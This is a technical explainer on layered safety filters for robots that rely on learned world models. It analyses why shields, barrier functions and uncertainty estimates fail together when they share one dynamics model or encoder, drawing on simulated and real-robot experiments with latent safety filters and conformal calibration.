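Cao and Bansal ran a simulation much like this example. They trained a world model on 1,500 recorded drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three existing latent safety filters let the car hit an obstacle, including one whose ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision. Another, ACoFi, adjusts its caution when its safety value differs from an updated estimate of that value. The difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because the value function had learned from the same faulty predictions. Cao and Bansal tested the filters one at a time and describe a single illustrative run, so the experiment shows that the filters can miss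 the same error but not how often they would all miss it together.

### A lower bound on joint failure

An optimistic error is a prediction that a dangerous action will turn out safely. For any demand,

P(all layers fail) ≥ P(optimistic error) × P(all layers accept, given that error)

The bound follows in one step because the left side counts all joint failures, while the right side counts only those that involve an optimistic error. It needs no assumption about independence and holds for any number of layers.

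If the model makes an optimistic error on 1 in 100 dangerous actions, and all three layers accept the action in 90% of those cases, at least 9,000 of every million dangerous actions get through. Careful programming of the existing layers does not reduce this number. A fourth layer can reduce it only by rejecting some of the actions that the other three accept because of the error.

The second factor is the product of three probabilities: that the shield accepts given the error, that the barrier function accepts given the error and the shield's approval, and that the uncertainty estimate accepts given all of that. When an error is as large as the one on the wet road, the shield and the barrier function accept almost every time, so even a shield that catches 99 percent of ordinary dangers may contribute nothing. The total then depends mainly on the uncertainty estimate. An ensemble that rejected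 70 percent of such actions would cut the total to about 3,000 in a million, while one that rejected none would leave it at 10,000.

### Why optimistic errors matter most

If the model had learned a braking rate of 3 m/s² on a road that allows 6, the car would have started braking 24 m from the obstacle and stopped 12 m short of it. Pessimistic errors like this one waste time, and too many of them make a robot useless. They can occasionally cause harm, for example when a car brakes hard in traffic for no reason, but they do not normally let a dangerous action past a safety layer.

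Planners also tend to select plans with optimistic prediction errors. A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more chances it has to find an overrated one. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that this is practically unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. If the set contains all small variations of some policy, every model ranks at least one pair in the wrong order unless it reproduces the true ranking exactly or rates all the policies as equally good. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies, although the proof covers only systems with finitely many states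 and actions.

The paper also shows how far ahead a planner can safely look. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation (a standard measure of the distance between distributions), and the effective planning horizon is at most 11 steps. Then the model cannot predict that one policy earns over one unit more reward than another when it actually earns over one unit less. For longer horizons, the bound on the size of such a reversal grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but a particular planner might never encounter it.

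Researchers have found this effect in some systems. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner inside a fixed world model for a simulated task with a cube. In the failed attempts, the robot's grasp missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search could not fix this error, so the researchers retrained the model on the failures, then retrained the planner. Success on the harder version of the task rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with another.

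Other results are milder. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return exceeded the return it received, by about 2 units when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 at 30 steps. The paper says some optimism was expected because of how the value function is trained, and it found no evidence that a planner using gradients exploited the model more than one using random samples. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step probably helped. Exploitation seems to depend heavily on the task and the planner, so an engineer would have to check for it in each system.

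Training an agent with a shield can concentrate errors in a similar way, even without a planner. In one scheme that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the agent receives a negative reward for each action that the shield replaces. It learns to avoid dangers that the shield recognizes, but receives no penalty for those that the shield wrongly accepts. For example, a policy might propose a million dangerous actions, of which the shield blocks 990,000. If training removes 90 percent of the blocked actions and none of the others, 109,000 dangerous actions remain. The shield still misses 10,000 of them, so its miss rate rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, although the number of accidents is unchanged. If the wrongly accepted actions also earn high rewards, the agent will propose them more often and accidents will increase.

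### One world model behind every part

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a latent safety filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It is hard to write equations for a soft bag full of candy, so they trained a world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the candy spilled.

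A failure classifier gives each latent z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent represents a failure, such as candy on the table. The classifier recognizes only failures that have already happened. To find states from which a spill is unavoidable, the researchers train a safety value V using the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent that the dynamics model predicts after action a. If the model gives several possible latents, the equation averages their values. The equation rates a state by its present condition or by the best future available from it, whichever is worse. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. The backup policy chooses the action with the highest V(z′). The filter allows the proposed action if its predicted V(z′) is above a threshold ε, and otherwise switches to the backup policy.

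The researchers train V and the backup policy entirely on the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn without spilling more candy. But this training also passes every error in the dynamics model on to both of them.

The maximum in the equation also makes optimistic errors spread more easily than pessimistic ones. Suppose a state has ten possible escape maneuvers, all of which would fail, and the model wrongly predicts success for each with probability 0.05. If these errors are independent, there is a probability of about 0.4 that at least one maneuver appears to work, in which case V rates the state as safe. For V to rate a state as unsafe when all ten maneuvers work, the model would have to misjudge all ten. The optimistic error also affects the backup policy, which selects the maneuver that the model overrates.

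The method worked well with good data. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with an exact solution and found that the filter wrongly rated only 0.3 percent of states as safe. On the real arm, a deliberately poor policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

Nakamura and colleagues then replayed a recorded unsafe motion with other bags. The filter still prevented spills from Skittles bags of different colors, but it failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more like paper. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill, but the backup policy could not prevent it. They suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, while the dynamics model could not predict how the new ones would move. If so, this is a real counterpart to the wet road example,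 although it rests on very few trials.

Missing data can also make the filter too pessimistic. When the researchers trained the driving model on data without right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The model lacked data on an escape route, whereas with the M&M's it lacked data on a danger. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and they leave for future work how errors spread from one component to the next.

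Later work added further layers to this design. UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), takes its uncertainty estimate from the world model and uses it to penalize overly optimistic safety values in unfamiliar situations. In their paper on latent barrier functions, Nakamura and colleagues turn the safety value itself into a barrier function. Their layer accepts an action if

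V(z′) − ε ≥ α(V(z) − ε)

where α is now a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Whenever the current value V(z) is above ε, an action that meets this condition also has a predicted value of at least ε. The original filter would therefore accept it too, apart from borderline cases. An engineer who installed the original filter behind the barrier function, with the same threshold, would have two layers on the diagram and almost no added protection, even against errors that have nothing to do with the world model.

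### Faults that the layers do not share

Each layer also has faults of its own, and layering still helps against these:

- **Solver failures.** A barrier layer has to solve an optimization problem at every step. Kushwaha and Biron list infeasibility, where no action meets the condition, and deadlock, where the robot gets stuck, among the open problems. If the software passes the original action through when its solver fails, a shield that simulates braking can still stop the car.
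- **Errors in a learned safety value.** In the latent barrier paper, Nakamura and colleagues found that a value function trained only on the backup policy's cautious behavior gives poor estimates for ordinary task actions, such as dragging the bag along the table. Another problem is that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can make the value jump suddenly at the edge of the safe set, so it gives little warning beforehand. A shield that runs the dynamics model forward and checks the result against a separate safety rule has neither fault.
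- **Badly set thresholds.** In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy note that engineers often choose a positive value to allow for numerical errors and delays. They used 0.4 in the simulated block-lifting task and 0.3 on the real arm. Finding a good setting can be difficult. When they halved the risk threshold of a rival method from 0.1 to 0.05, violations fell only from 28 to 22 percent of runs, while unfinished runs rose from 4 to 70 percent. If one layer's threshold is too loose, a layer with a stricter one can catch what it misses.
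- **Slow calculations.** A shield that simulates many steps may not finish before the robot has to act. Bastani suggests a time limit, after which the shield treats the next state as unrecoverable and uses the backup policy.

These faults stay separate only if the layers use separate software. Two layers that call the same faulty solver can fail together, no matter how different their formulas are.

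## What if the layers share a description of the state that leaves something out?

A better dynamics model would have saved the car on the wet road, but not if the shared encoder had discarded the road's wet shine.

### Contaminated fibers

Let x be the true state of the world, including things no sensor measures. The sensors turn x into an observation g(x), and the encoder E turns it into the latent z = E(g(x)). The fiber of a latent is the set of states that produce it. An action u is dangerous in a state if the backup policy could no longer save the robot afterwards, and safe otherwise. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for u if u is dangerous in one of its states and safe in another.

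Their proof that contamination defeats every latent safety filter is short. Let r(z, u) be any rule that accepts or refuses action u after reading latent z. If states x and x′ have the same latent, r receives the same inputs and gives the same answer in both. On a contaminated fiber, the right answer is to refuse in one state and accept in the other, so r is wrong in at least one of them.

A shield, a barrier function and an ensemble that all read the same latent, combined by any voting scheme, still amount to one function of z and u. Their outputs can differ. The shield might accept the action in both states while the barrier function refuses it in both. A stack that stops whenever one layer refuses would then avoid the accident, but it would also refuse the action in the state where it was harmless. On a contaminated fiber, extra layers can only replace missed dangers with needless refusals.

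The contamination comes from the sensors if the two states produce the same observation, g(x) = g(x′), and from the encoder if the observations differ. When the sensors are the source, earlier observations can sometimes replace an extra sensor if they showed the difference between the states.

### Why an encoder drops something in plain view

A common way to train a world model is to make the next latent easy to predict while keeping the latents spread out, so that the encoder cannot make prediction trivial by mapping everything to one point. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can do both perfectly and still discard every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small disturbance grows or persists unless a controller corrects it. The proof uses a system whose stable part evolves without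 influence from the unstable part. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict it without error, and its latents can be as spread out as the training requires.

They add a third aim, reconstructing the robot's actions from the latents before and after them, so the encoder has to keep whatever the actions changed. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a simple controller built on the latents failed in all ten trials without this addition and succeeded in all ten with it. Two planners that search over whole action sequences succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials even without it, so the original encoder had kept at least some of the information.

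Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, perfect reconstruction preserves everything the robot's actions can reach within the chosen number of steps. This guarantee does not cover an obstacle that the robot cannot move.

### A block in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested such an obstacle in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped corridor to a goal, and a block sits in one of seven open cells. The encoders receive two small camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so the block appears only in the images. Each action is five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that would follow.

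The researchers compared three filter designs:

- **Planner's latent.** A classifier learns to recognize dangerous actions from the latent that the planner uses, and the world model stays as it was.
- **Jointly trained latent.** The safety labels also enter the training of the world model, so the planner's latent has to help predict safety as well.
- **Separate safety encoder.** A second encoder learns from the safety labels alone. It compresses the observation to 20 numbers, against 192 for the planner's latent.

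They used conformal calibration to give the three filters the same target of missing at most 2 percent of dangerous actions. The classifier scores how dangerous an action looks, and the filter refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers scored 598 dangerous actions held out of training and took the 11th-lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 11 in 599, or just under 2 percent.

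| Result | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

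The scene pairs are the most direct test of the encoders. Each of the 600 pairs shows the same ball, goal and action, with the block in a different cell, so that the action is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. In a typical pair, the two latents differed by about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The block was visible in the images, so the encoder had dropped it, even though its training included the action reconstruction of Toso and colleagues. This is unsurprising because pushing the ball never moves the block.

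Mootz and colleagues cannot count contaminated fibers directly, because every recorded image produces a slightly different latent, so they group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole cell to refuse a dangerous action in it, so to refuse every recorded danger it must refuse at least that share of the safe actions. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the planner's latent, 94 to 96 percent for the jointly trained one and 44 to 46 percent for the safety encoder.

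These figures depend on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent groups, the safety encoder's overlap fell to 37 percent. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, which is why the real filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap implies. The overlap is better for comparing encoders than for predicting how a finished filter will behave.

The filter on the planner's latent stopped the ball short of its goal in 61 percent of the runs with a reachable goal. With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, but it also hit walls more often, in 6 percent of 150 runs. A collision of either kind ended 7 percent of runs with the safety encoder, 4 percent with the planner's latent, 1 percent with the jointly trained latent and 48 percent with no filter. Compared with the planner's latent, the safety encoder therefore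 made the robot much more useful but no safer overall. Part of the difference in collisions probably arises because a stopped ball hits nothing. But with a reference filter that read the true state, the planner reached 74 percent of goals and hit walls in only 3 percent of runs, so the safety encoder may have made some avoidable mistakes. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, and a few more or fewer collisions would change these percentages.

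A shield that simulates several steps ahead would also need a new dynamics model for a separate safety encoder's latents. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, found that adapting a general-purpose vision encoder to the safety task substantially improved collision avoidance. But the adaptation changed the latents, so they could no longer use the dynamics model they had trained on the old ones. The maze filter avoids this problem because its classifier judges an action directly.

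### What an average guarantee can hide

All three maze filters met the 2 percent target, within sampling error, including the one that could not detect the block. The target applies to the average miss rate over all dangerous actions, and a filter can recognize many dangers from the ball's position and speed and the fixed walls. If the block accounts for 1 in 10 dangerous actions, a filter that misses 15.3 percent of those and 0.3 percent of the others misses 1.8 percent on average.

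If three layers in a stack each miss 2 percent of dangerous actions independently, 8 in a million get past all three. If all three instead read this latent and accept the same 15.3 percent of the block's dangerous actions, at least 15,300 in a million get through. Each layer could still pass its own calibration test and have a correct certificate.

Statisticians know this problem well. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95 percent of patients on average. Those ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more often for older patients. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee a 95 percent chance of being right for every individual.

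One way to protect every large group is to lower the average miss rate. If a filter misses at most 0.2 percent of all dangerous actions, it misses at most 2 percent of any group that makes up a tenth of them. Barber and colleagues prove, for prediction ranges, that no method giving this kind of protection to every such group can do much better than this crude approach. But such a strict target can make a filter refuse many safe actions. In the maze data, at a target of 0.2 percent, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67 percent of safe actions and the filter on the safety encoder refused 28 percent.

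Engineers can do better if they name the group in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures that guarantee coverage within a large region chosen beforehand. An engineer who has thought of blocks could calibrate a filter only on dangers that blocks cause. This would work well with the safety encoder. But a score computed from the planner's latent is practically the same wherever the block is, so the threshold would have to fall until the filter refused almost every action that a block somewhere in the maze could make dangerous. An engineer who has not thought of blocks would have no reason to run the separate calibration.

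The guarantee also assumes that new dangerous actions come from the same source as the calibration data, which were random pushes in the maze. A planner chooses its actions and may favor exactly those whose danger is missing from the shared latent. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work.

### What the sensors never recorded

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a real robot arm on two tasks where a color camera missed something that mattered for safety.

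In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A color camera can show that wax has melted but not how hot it is, whereas an infrared camera measures its temperature directly. The researchers trained one latent safety filter on color images and another on color and infrared images, then ran each 20 times. The filter trained with infrared lifted the pan in time in every trial, while the color-only filter failed in 85 percent of trials. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning the current observations do not reveal whether the robot is violating a safety limit.

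The color-only filter's backup policy also failed. It usually left the pan on the hotplate, even though the filter intervened at a lower temperature on average than the one with infrared. A simulation suggests why. In it, a vehicle overheats inside a hot zone but looks burnt to the color camera only after it leaves. The color-only backup policy learned to stay in the zone, where the vehicle kept overheating but the camera never showed the damage. A stack that shares such a backup policy would fail even if one of its layers detected the danger in time.

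The second task involved a prediction gap, in which the sensors show a failure once it has happened but not that it is coming. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The color camera could see spilled rice on the plate but not the inside of the bottle. A touch sensor on the gripper gave evidence of whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the color-only world model gave a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the short action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

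To find estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the situation is safe before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it. The researchers estimate a lower bound on this score by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output and checking how well its probabilities match the labels.

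For the wax, the score was 0.22 with color images and 0.80 with infrared. Ordinary accuracy was much closer, at 87 and 97 percent, because most of the recorded moments were safe and a classifier can be accurate by guessing "safe" most of the time. Since the classifier reads the encoder's output, a low score could mean either that the camera missed the information or that the encoder dropped it. An engineer would have to test a second encoder on the same images to find out which.

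For the rice, color images scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see, so the mutual-information test doesn't reveal a prediction gap. To check for one, Kim and colleagues use a second test. They run the world model forward 16 steps from recorded situations and compare the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The two rice models did almost equally well overall, scoring 0.988 and 0.991 out of 1. But in the cases where they disagreed, the color-only model was right about a quarter of the time and the model with touch about three-quarters.

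The researchers also tried to make the color-only robots safer without adding a sensor at run time. For the wax, they trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from color input. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it still could not read the temperature, and its mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, so it intervened earlier than the filter with a real infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures.

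For the rice, they used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12 percent of spills. The resulting color-only filter refused any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, while the filter with touch allowed pours with a probability of up to 24 percent. With either filter, 14 percent of full-bottle trials ended in a spill. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the pour in 60 percent of trials and the color-only filter in 18 percent. Full and empty bottles look alike to the camera, so the color-only filter could prevent more spills only by refusing more harmless pours.

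### Two margins between the latent and the real robot

A barrier function that works on latents keeps the latent inside a safe set, provided that the dynamics model is right. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out when the real system stays safe too. Let γ be the largest difference between the latent's real rate of change and the rate that the dynamics model predicts, and let L be the steepest slope of the barrier function h. If the layer enforces its condition with α(h) = αh, where α is now a constant, the real rate of change satisfies

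dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lγ

When h falls to −Lγ/α, the right side is zero and h cannot fall further. An engineer can therefore allow for the model's error by tightening the barrier by Lγ/α. Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. With L = 1, γ = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a distance of 5. The vehicles kept the required distance even when a disturbance constantly pushed them together.

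The theorem also requires that no unsafe state can produce a latent inside the tightened barrier, including the extra margin. The vehicle example meets this condition because the researchers designed its encoder by hand to keep the vehicles' relative position. With a learned encoder, a single unsafe state rules out its whole fiber, which is the set of all states that map to the same latent. If every fiber contains an unsafe state, the theorem cannot certify anything, however accurate the dynamics model is.

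In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues turn this condition into a second margin. They choose a reference state on each fiber and measure how far true safety can drop below it among the other reachable states on the fiber. The largest such drop is the fiber defect, D. If the barrier function never overstates the safety of the reference state, and the robot starts inside the set that the barrier function protects, then

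true safety ≥ −(Lγ/α + largest D)

To guarantee that true safety never falls below zero, the engineer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the layer can still enforce it.

The size of the defect depends on how the discarded quantity behaves. In one example, the discarded quantity settles down by itself. The barrier function gives 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. If the quantity settles less strongly, true safety can fall below zero while the barrier function still gives 0.5. If it grows without limit, does not show up in the latent and keeps reducing safety, the defect is infinite and no margin is large enough.

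Mootz and colleagues studied a cart that balances a pole on a 4-meter track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position and speed. They ran the controller twice with the same initial pole motion but different initial cart positions and speeds. The latents were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The dynamics model predicted the latents perfectly in both runs, so a monitor of prediction error would have raised no alarm.

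The researchers also trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole. The two encoders in each pair differed only in whether training required the cart's position to be readable from the latent. With this requirement, the median estimated defect fell from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the center of the track and 0 at its ends. After the researchers subtracted both margins, a usable safe region remained for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the requirement, and for none of the 29 they could evaluate that were trained without it.

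These are estimates from sampled runs, not certificates, and the encoders read the true state instead of camera images. All but one of the encoders without the requirement kept the cart on the track. But prediction error would have been a poor guide for choosing between the two kinds of encoder, because their error ranges overlapped and the encoders that kept the cart's position had a slightly larger error on average.

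## Can an uncertainty estimate reveal that the shared model is wrong?

If an error in the shared model leads the shield and the barrier function to accept a dangerous action, only the uncertainty estimate can still stop the robot. Researchers have tried several warning signals for latent safety filters. UNISafe uses disagreement within an ensemble, ACoFi compares each safety rating with a revised rating one step later, and Cao and Bansal's filter compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes.

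### Disagreement within an ensemble

UNISafe adds an ensemble to the kind of latent safety filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built for the bag of Skittles. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the researchers train a world model, freeze it, and use its encoder to turn the training recordings into latents. They then train five or ten small networks, each from a different random start, to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. Each network predicts a distribution, with a mean and a spread.

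A divergence score measures how far apart these distributions are:

score = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the single distributions

Entropy measures spread. Suppose a tower of blocks wobbles unpredictably when the robot touches it. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, because all the networks have learned how random the tower is. If each network makes a narrow prediction but the predictions lie far apart, the averaged distribution is much wider than any one of them and the score is high. The score should therefore rise when data is lacking, but not because of ordinary randomness.

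Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold. For a simulated block task, the researchers held back 100 recordings and found, for each one, the score that 95 percent of its steps stayed below. They then chose a threshold that about 95 percent of those 100 scores stayed below. If a new run resembles the recordings, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 5 percent of its steps set off the alarm. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar situations the ensemble misses, since nobody has a representative sample of those to calibrate on.

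UNISafe treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. If u is the divergence score, τ the threshold and κ a positive constant, the failure score ℓ(z) from the safety Bellman equation becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) }

When u exceeds τ, the second term is negative, so the state counts as a failure even if nothing has fallen over. The backup policy then learns to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations. While the robot is running, the filter takes over if the proposed action's score is above the threshold or the predicted safety value is too low. If the backup policy's own action also scores above the threshold, the researchers suggest halting the robot and asking a person for help.

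In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starts, the task policy failed 41 percent of the time without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. In a harder version, with different block sizes, weights and friction, the failure rates were 52, 49 and 22 percent. UNISafe also ran out of time in 14 percent of the harder runs, which never happened with the ordinary filter. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded motions that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 82 percent of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe.

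Much of this benefit seems to come from making up for gaps in the training data. In a car simulation, the training data combined 1,000 cautious drives with a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in failure. With 50 random drives, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states) was 84 percent for the ordinary filter and 93 percent for UNISafe. With 500, both reached 97 percent. The threshold also matters, since raising it by 0.3 in another car test increased the share of unsafe states that the filter rated as safe from 5 to 56 percent.

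UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbance arises while the robot runs. The paper also warns that the world model can mispredict a transition that looks familiar, and that an ensemble trained separately from the world model may not capture the model's true uncertainty.

### Imagined futures that drift back to familiar ground

UNISafe trains its safety value for the block task on imagined futures of up to 30 steps. Disagreement may be a reliable guide for the next step but not for such a long prediction. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* for recurrent state-space models, the type of latent dynamics model in the Dreamer designs used by UNISafe and by Cao and Bansal.

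The researchers trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run, and gave each model an ensemble of five networks. For each model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest, then ran the model forward for 50 steps without new observations. They decoded the body's position from each latent and ran the same actions in the simulator to get the true positions.

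From familiar starts, average disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was initially high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect. The dynamics model tends to predict latents in regions where it had plenty of training data, and once the imagined trajectory reaches those regions, all five networks make similar predictions. Those predictions may well be correct for the imagined state, but the real body is in a different position.

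The familiar regions also seemed to be those in which the robot performs well, and the models systematically overestimated the reward. Overestimation is the dangerous error for a safety layer, because the model may predict that a walker regains its stride when it should have fallen. The UNISafe paper illustrates a similar problem with a car that drives into a failure zone missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will reappear in a safe place. UNISafe therefore scores the whole transition, meaning the latent together with the action, rather than only the resulting latent. A variant that judged only the resulting latent rated 44 percent of unsafe states as safe.

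Scoring transitions helps catch a sudden jump. The worst moment of an imagined future determines its safety value, so one high score marks the whole future as unsafe, even if every later step looks ordinary. A gradual drift is harder to catch. In the runs from familiar starts, average disagreement never rose, so there may be no single step where the ensemble's disagreement would reveal the error.

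Earlier researchers found that when models work with joint positions and velocities instead of images, disagreement within an ensemble does reflect the error that builds up over a long prediction. Berger and colleagues show an example with a simulated running robot. When it started from an unfamiliar state, the predictions became unstable, and error and disagreement were both high. Image-based models behave differently, so good results with ensembles that use joint positions and velocities are weak evidence that an ensemble will work in a latent space.

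The evidence for the attractor effect is still preliminary. Berger and colleagues show the drift in a two-dimensional projection of the best training run on each task, and they describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. They suspect that it comes from how these models learn to compress images, but they have no formal account of it and studied only one family of world models. The decoder also adds some error because it reconstructs positions imperfectly. New observations largely corrected the problem. When the model received a real observation at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts, and the large initial errors from unfamiliar starts shrank.

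Hansen and Wang are more optimistic about warning signals in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). They trained a different kind of world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals that need no ensemble. The first decodes a predicted latent into an image, re-encodes the image, and measures how far the new latent is from the original. The second repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results vary. The third measures how much the prediction is still changing near the end of its calculation. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the predicted video. Hansen and Wang conclude that world models go wrong mainly where training data are thin.

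Both results can be true. Hansen and Wang pooled sequences from many tasks, so a signal could score well partly by being higher on tasks that are harder to predict, whereas Berger and colleagues followed the signal step by step as an error grew. Hansen and Wang's test sequences also came from the same simulators as their training data, so the physics never changed. If a floor becomes slippery without looking any different, the model may have been trained on many floors that look like it, in which case a signal that detects sparse training data would miss the change.

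### Checking the safety value against its own revision

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do without an ensemble. Their method, ACoFi, looks for mistakes in the safety value itself. Before each action, the filter calculates Q, a learned safety rating of the proposed action. One step later the robot has a new observation, and the filter calculates a revised rating:

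R = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), V(z′) }

Here z is the latent before the action, z′ is the latent that the encoder infers afterwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Training adjusts Q to match R, so any remaining difference measures the error in the earlier rating. ACoFi records max(Q − R, 0), which counts only ratings that were too high.

The filter adds a margin to its threshold, based on the differences it has recorded. The margin tends to grow when it is too small to cover an overly optimistic rating, and to shrink after a series of accurate ratings. With this technique, called adaptive conformal inference, the share of steps where the margin is too small approaches a rate that the engineer chooses, even if conditions change. Huriot and colleagues set the rate at 20 percent in one car simulation.

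In another simulation, a car used camera images to navigate to a series of goals among obstacles. Over 1,000 steps, unsafe steps fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to 20 with the most cautious version of ACoFi. The average number of goals reached fell from 1.2 to 0.8, compared with 5.9 for the unfiltered policy. But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative, so the unsafe-step counts came from the same network that controlled the filter. They acknowledge that adapting to errors in this value protects the robot only if the errors correlate with changes in its real safety.

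ACoFi can miss an error in the shared model. Suppose that a car needs 2 m to turn away from an obstacle at the speed in the training data, but 3 m on a slippery floor. The car is on the slippery floor, 2.6 m from an obstacle. The critic, the network that supplies Q and V, has learned from imagined futures that any distance over 2 m is safe, so it rates the next action as safe. One step later, the car is 2.3 m away, slightly closer than predicted. The critic evaluates this real observation using the same wrong turning distance, so it rates the position as safe too. If the two ratings are equal, ACoFi records a difference of zero, although the crash is already unavoidable.

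### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal use the new observation more directly. At every step, their filter does the following:

1. The encoder infers the current latent z from the new observation. The filter measures the distance between z and the latent ẑ that the dynamics model had predicted for this moment.
2. The filter adds this error to a record of past errors and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius. The radius tends to grow after an error exceeds it and to shrink otherwise.
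3. The dynamics model predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. All latents within the radius of this prediction form the uncertainty set.
4. The filter searches the uncertainty set for the latent with the lowest safety value.
5. If even this value is above the threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

Cao and Bansal calculate an upper limit on the radius from recorded runs. Without this limit, the search could reach latents that do not correspond to any possible situation, and the filter would refuse harmless actions because of them. At the start of a run, when the filter has recorded few errors, it sets the radius to the limit and is therefore cautious.

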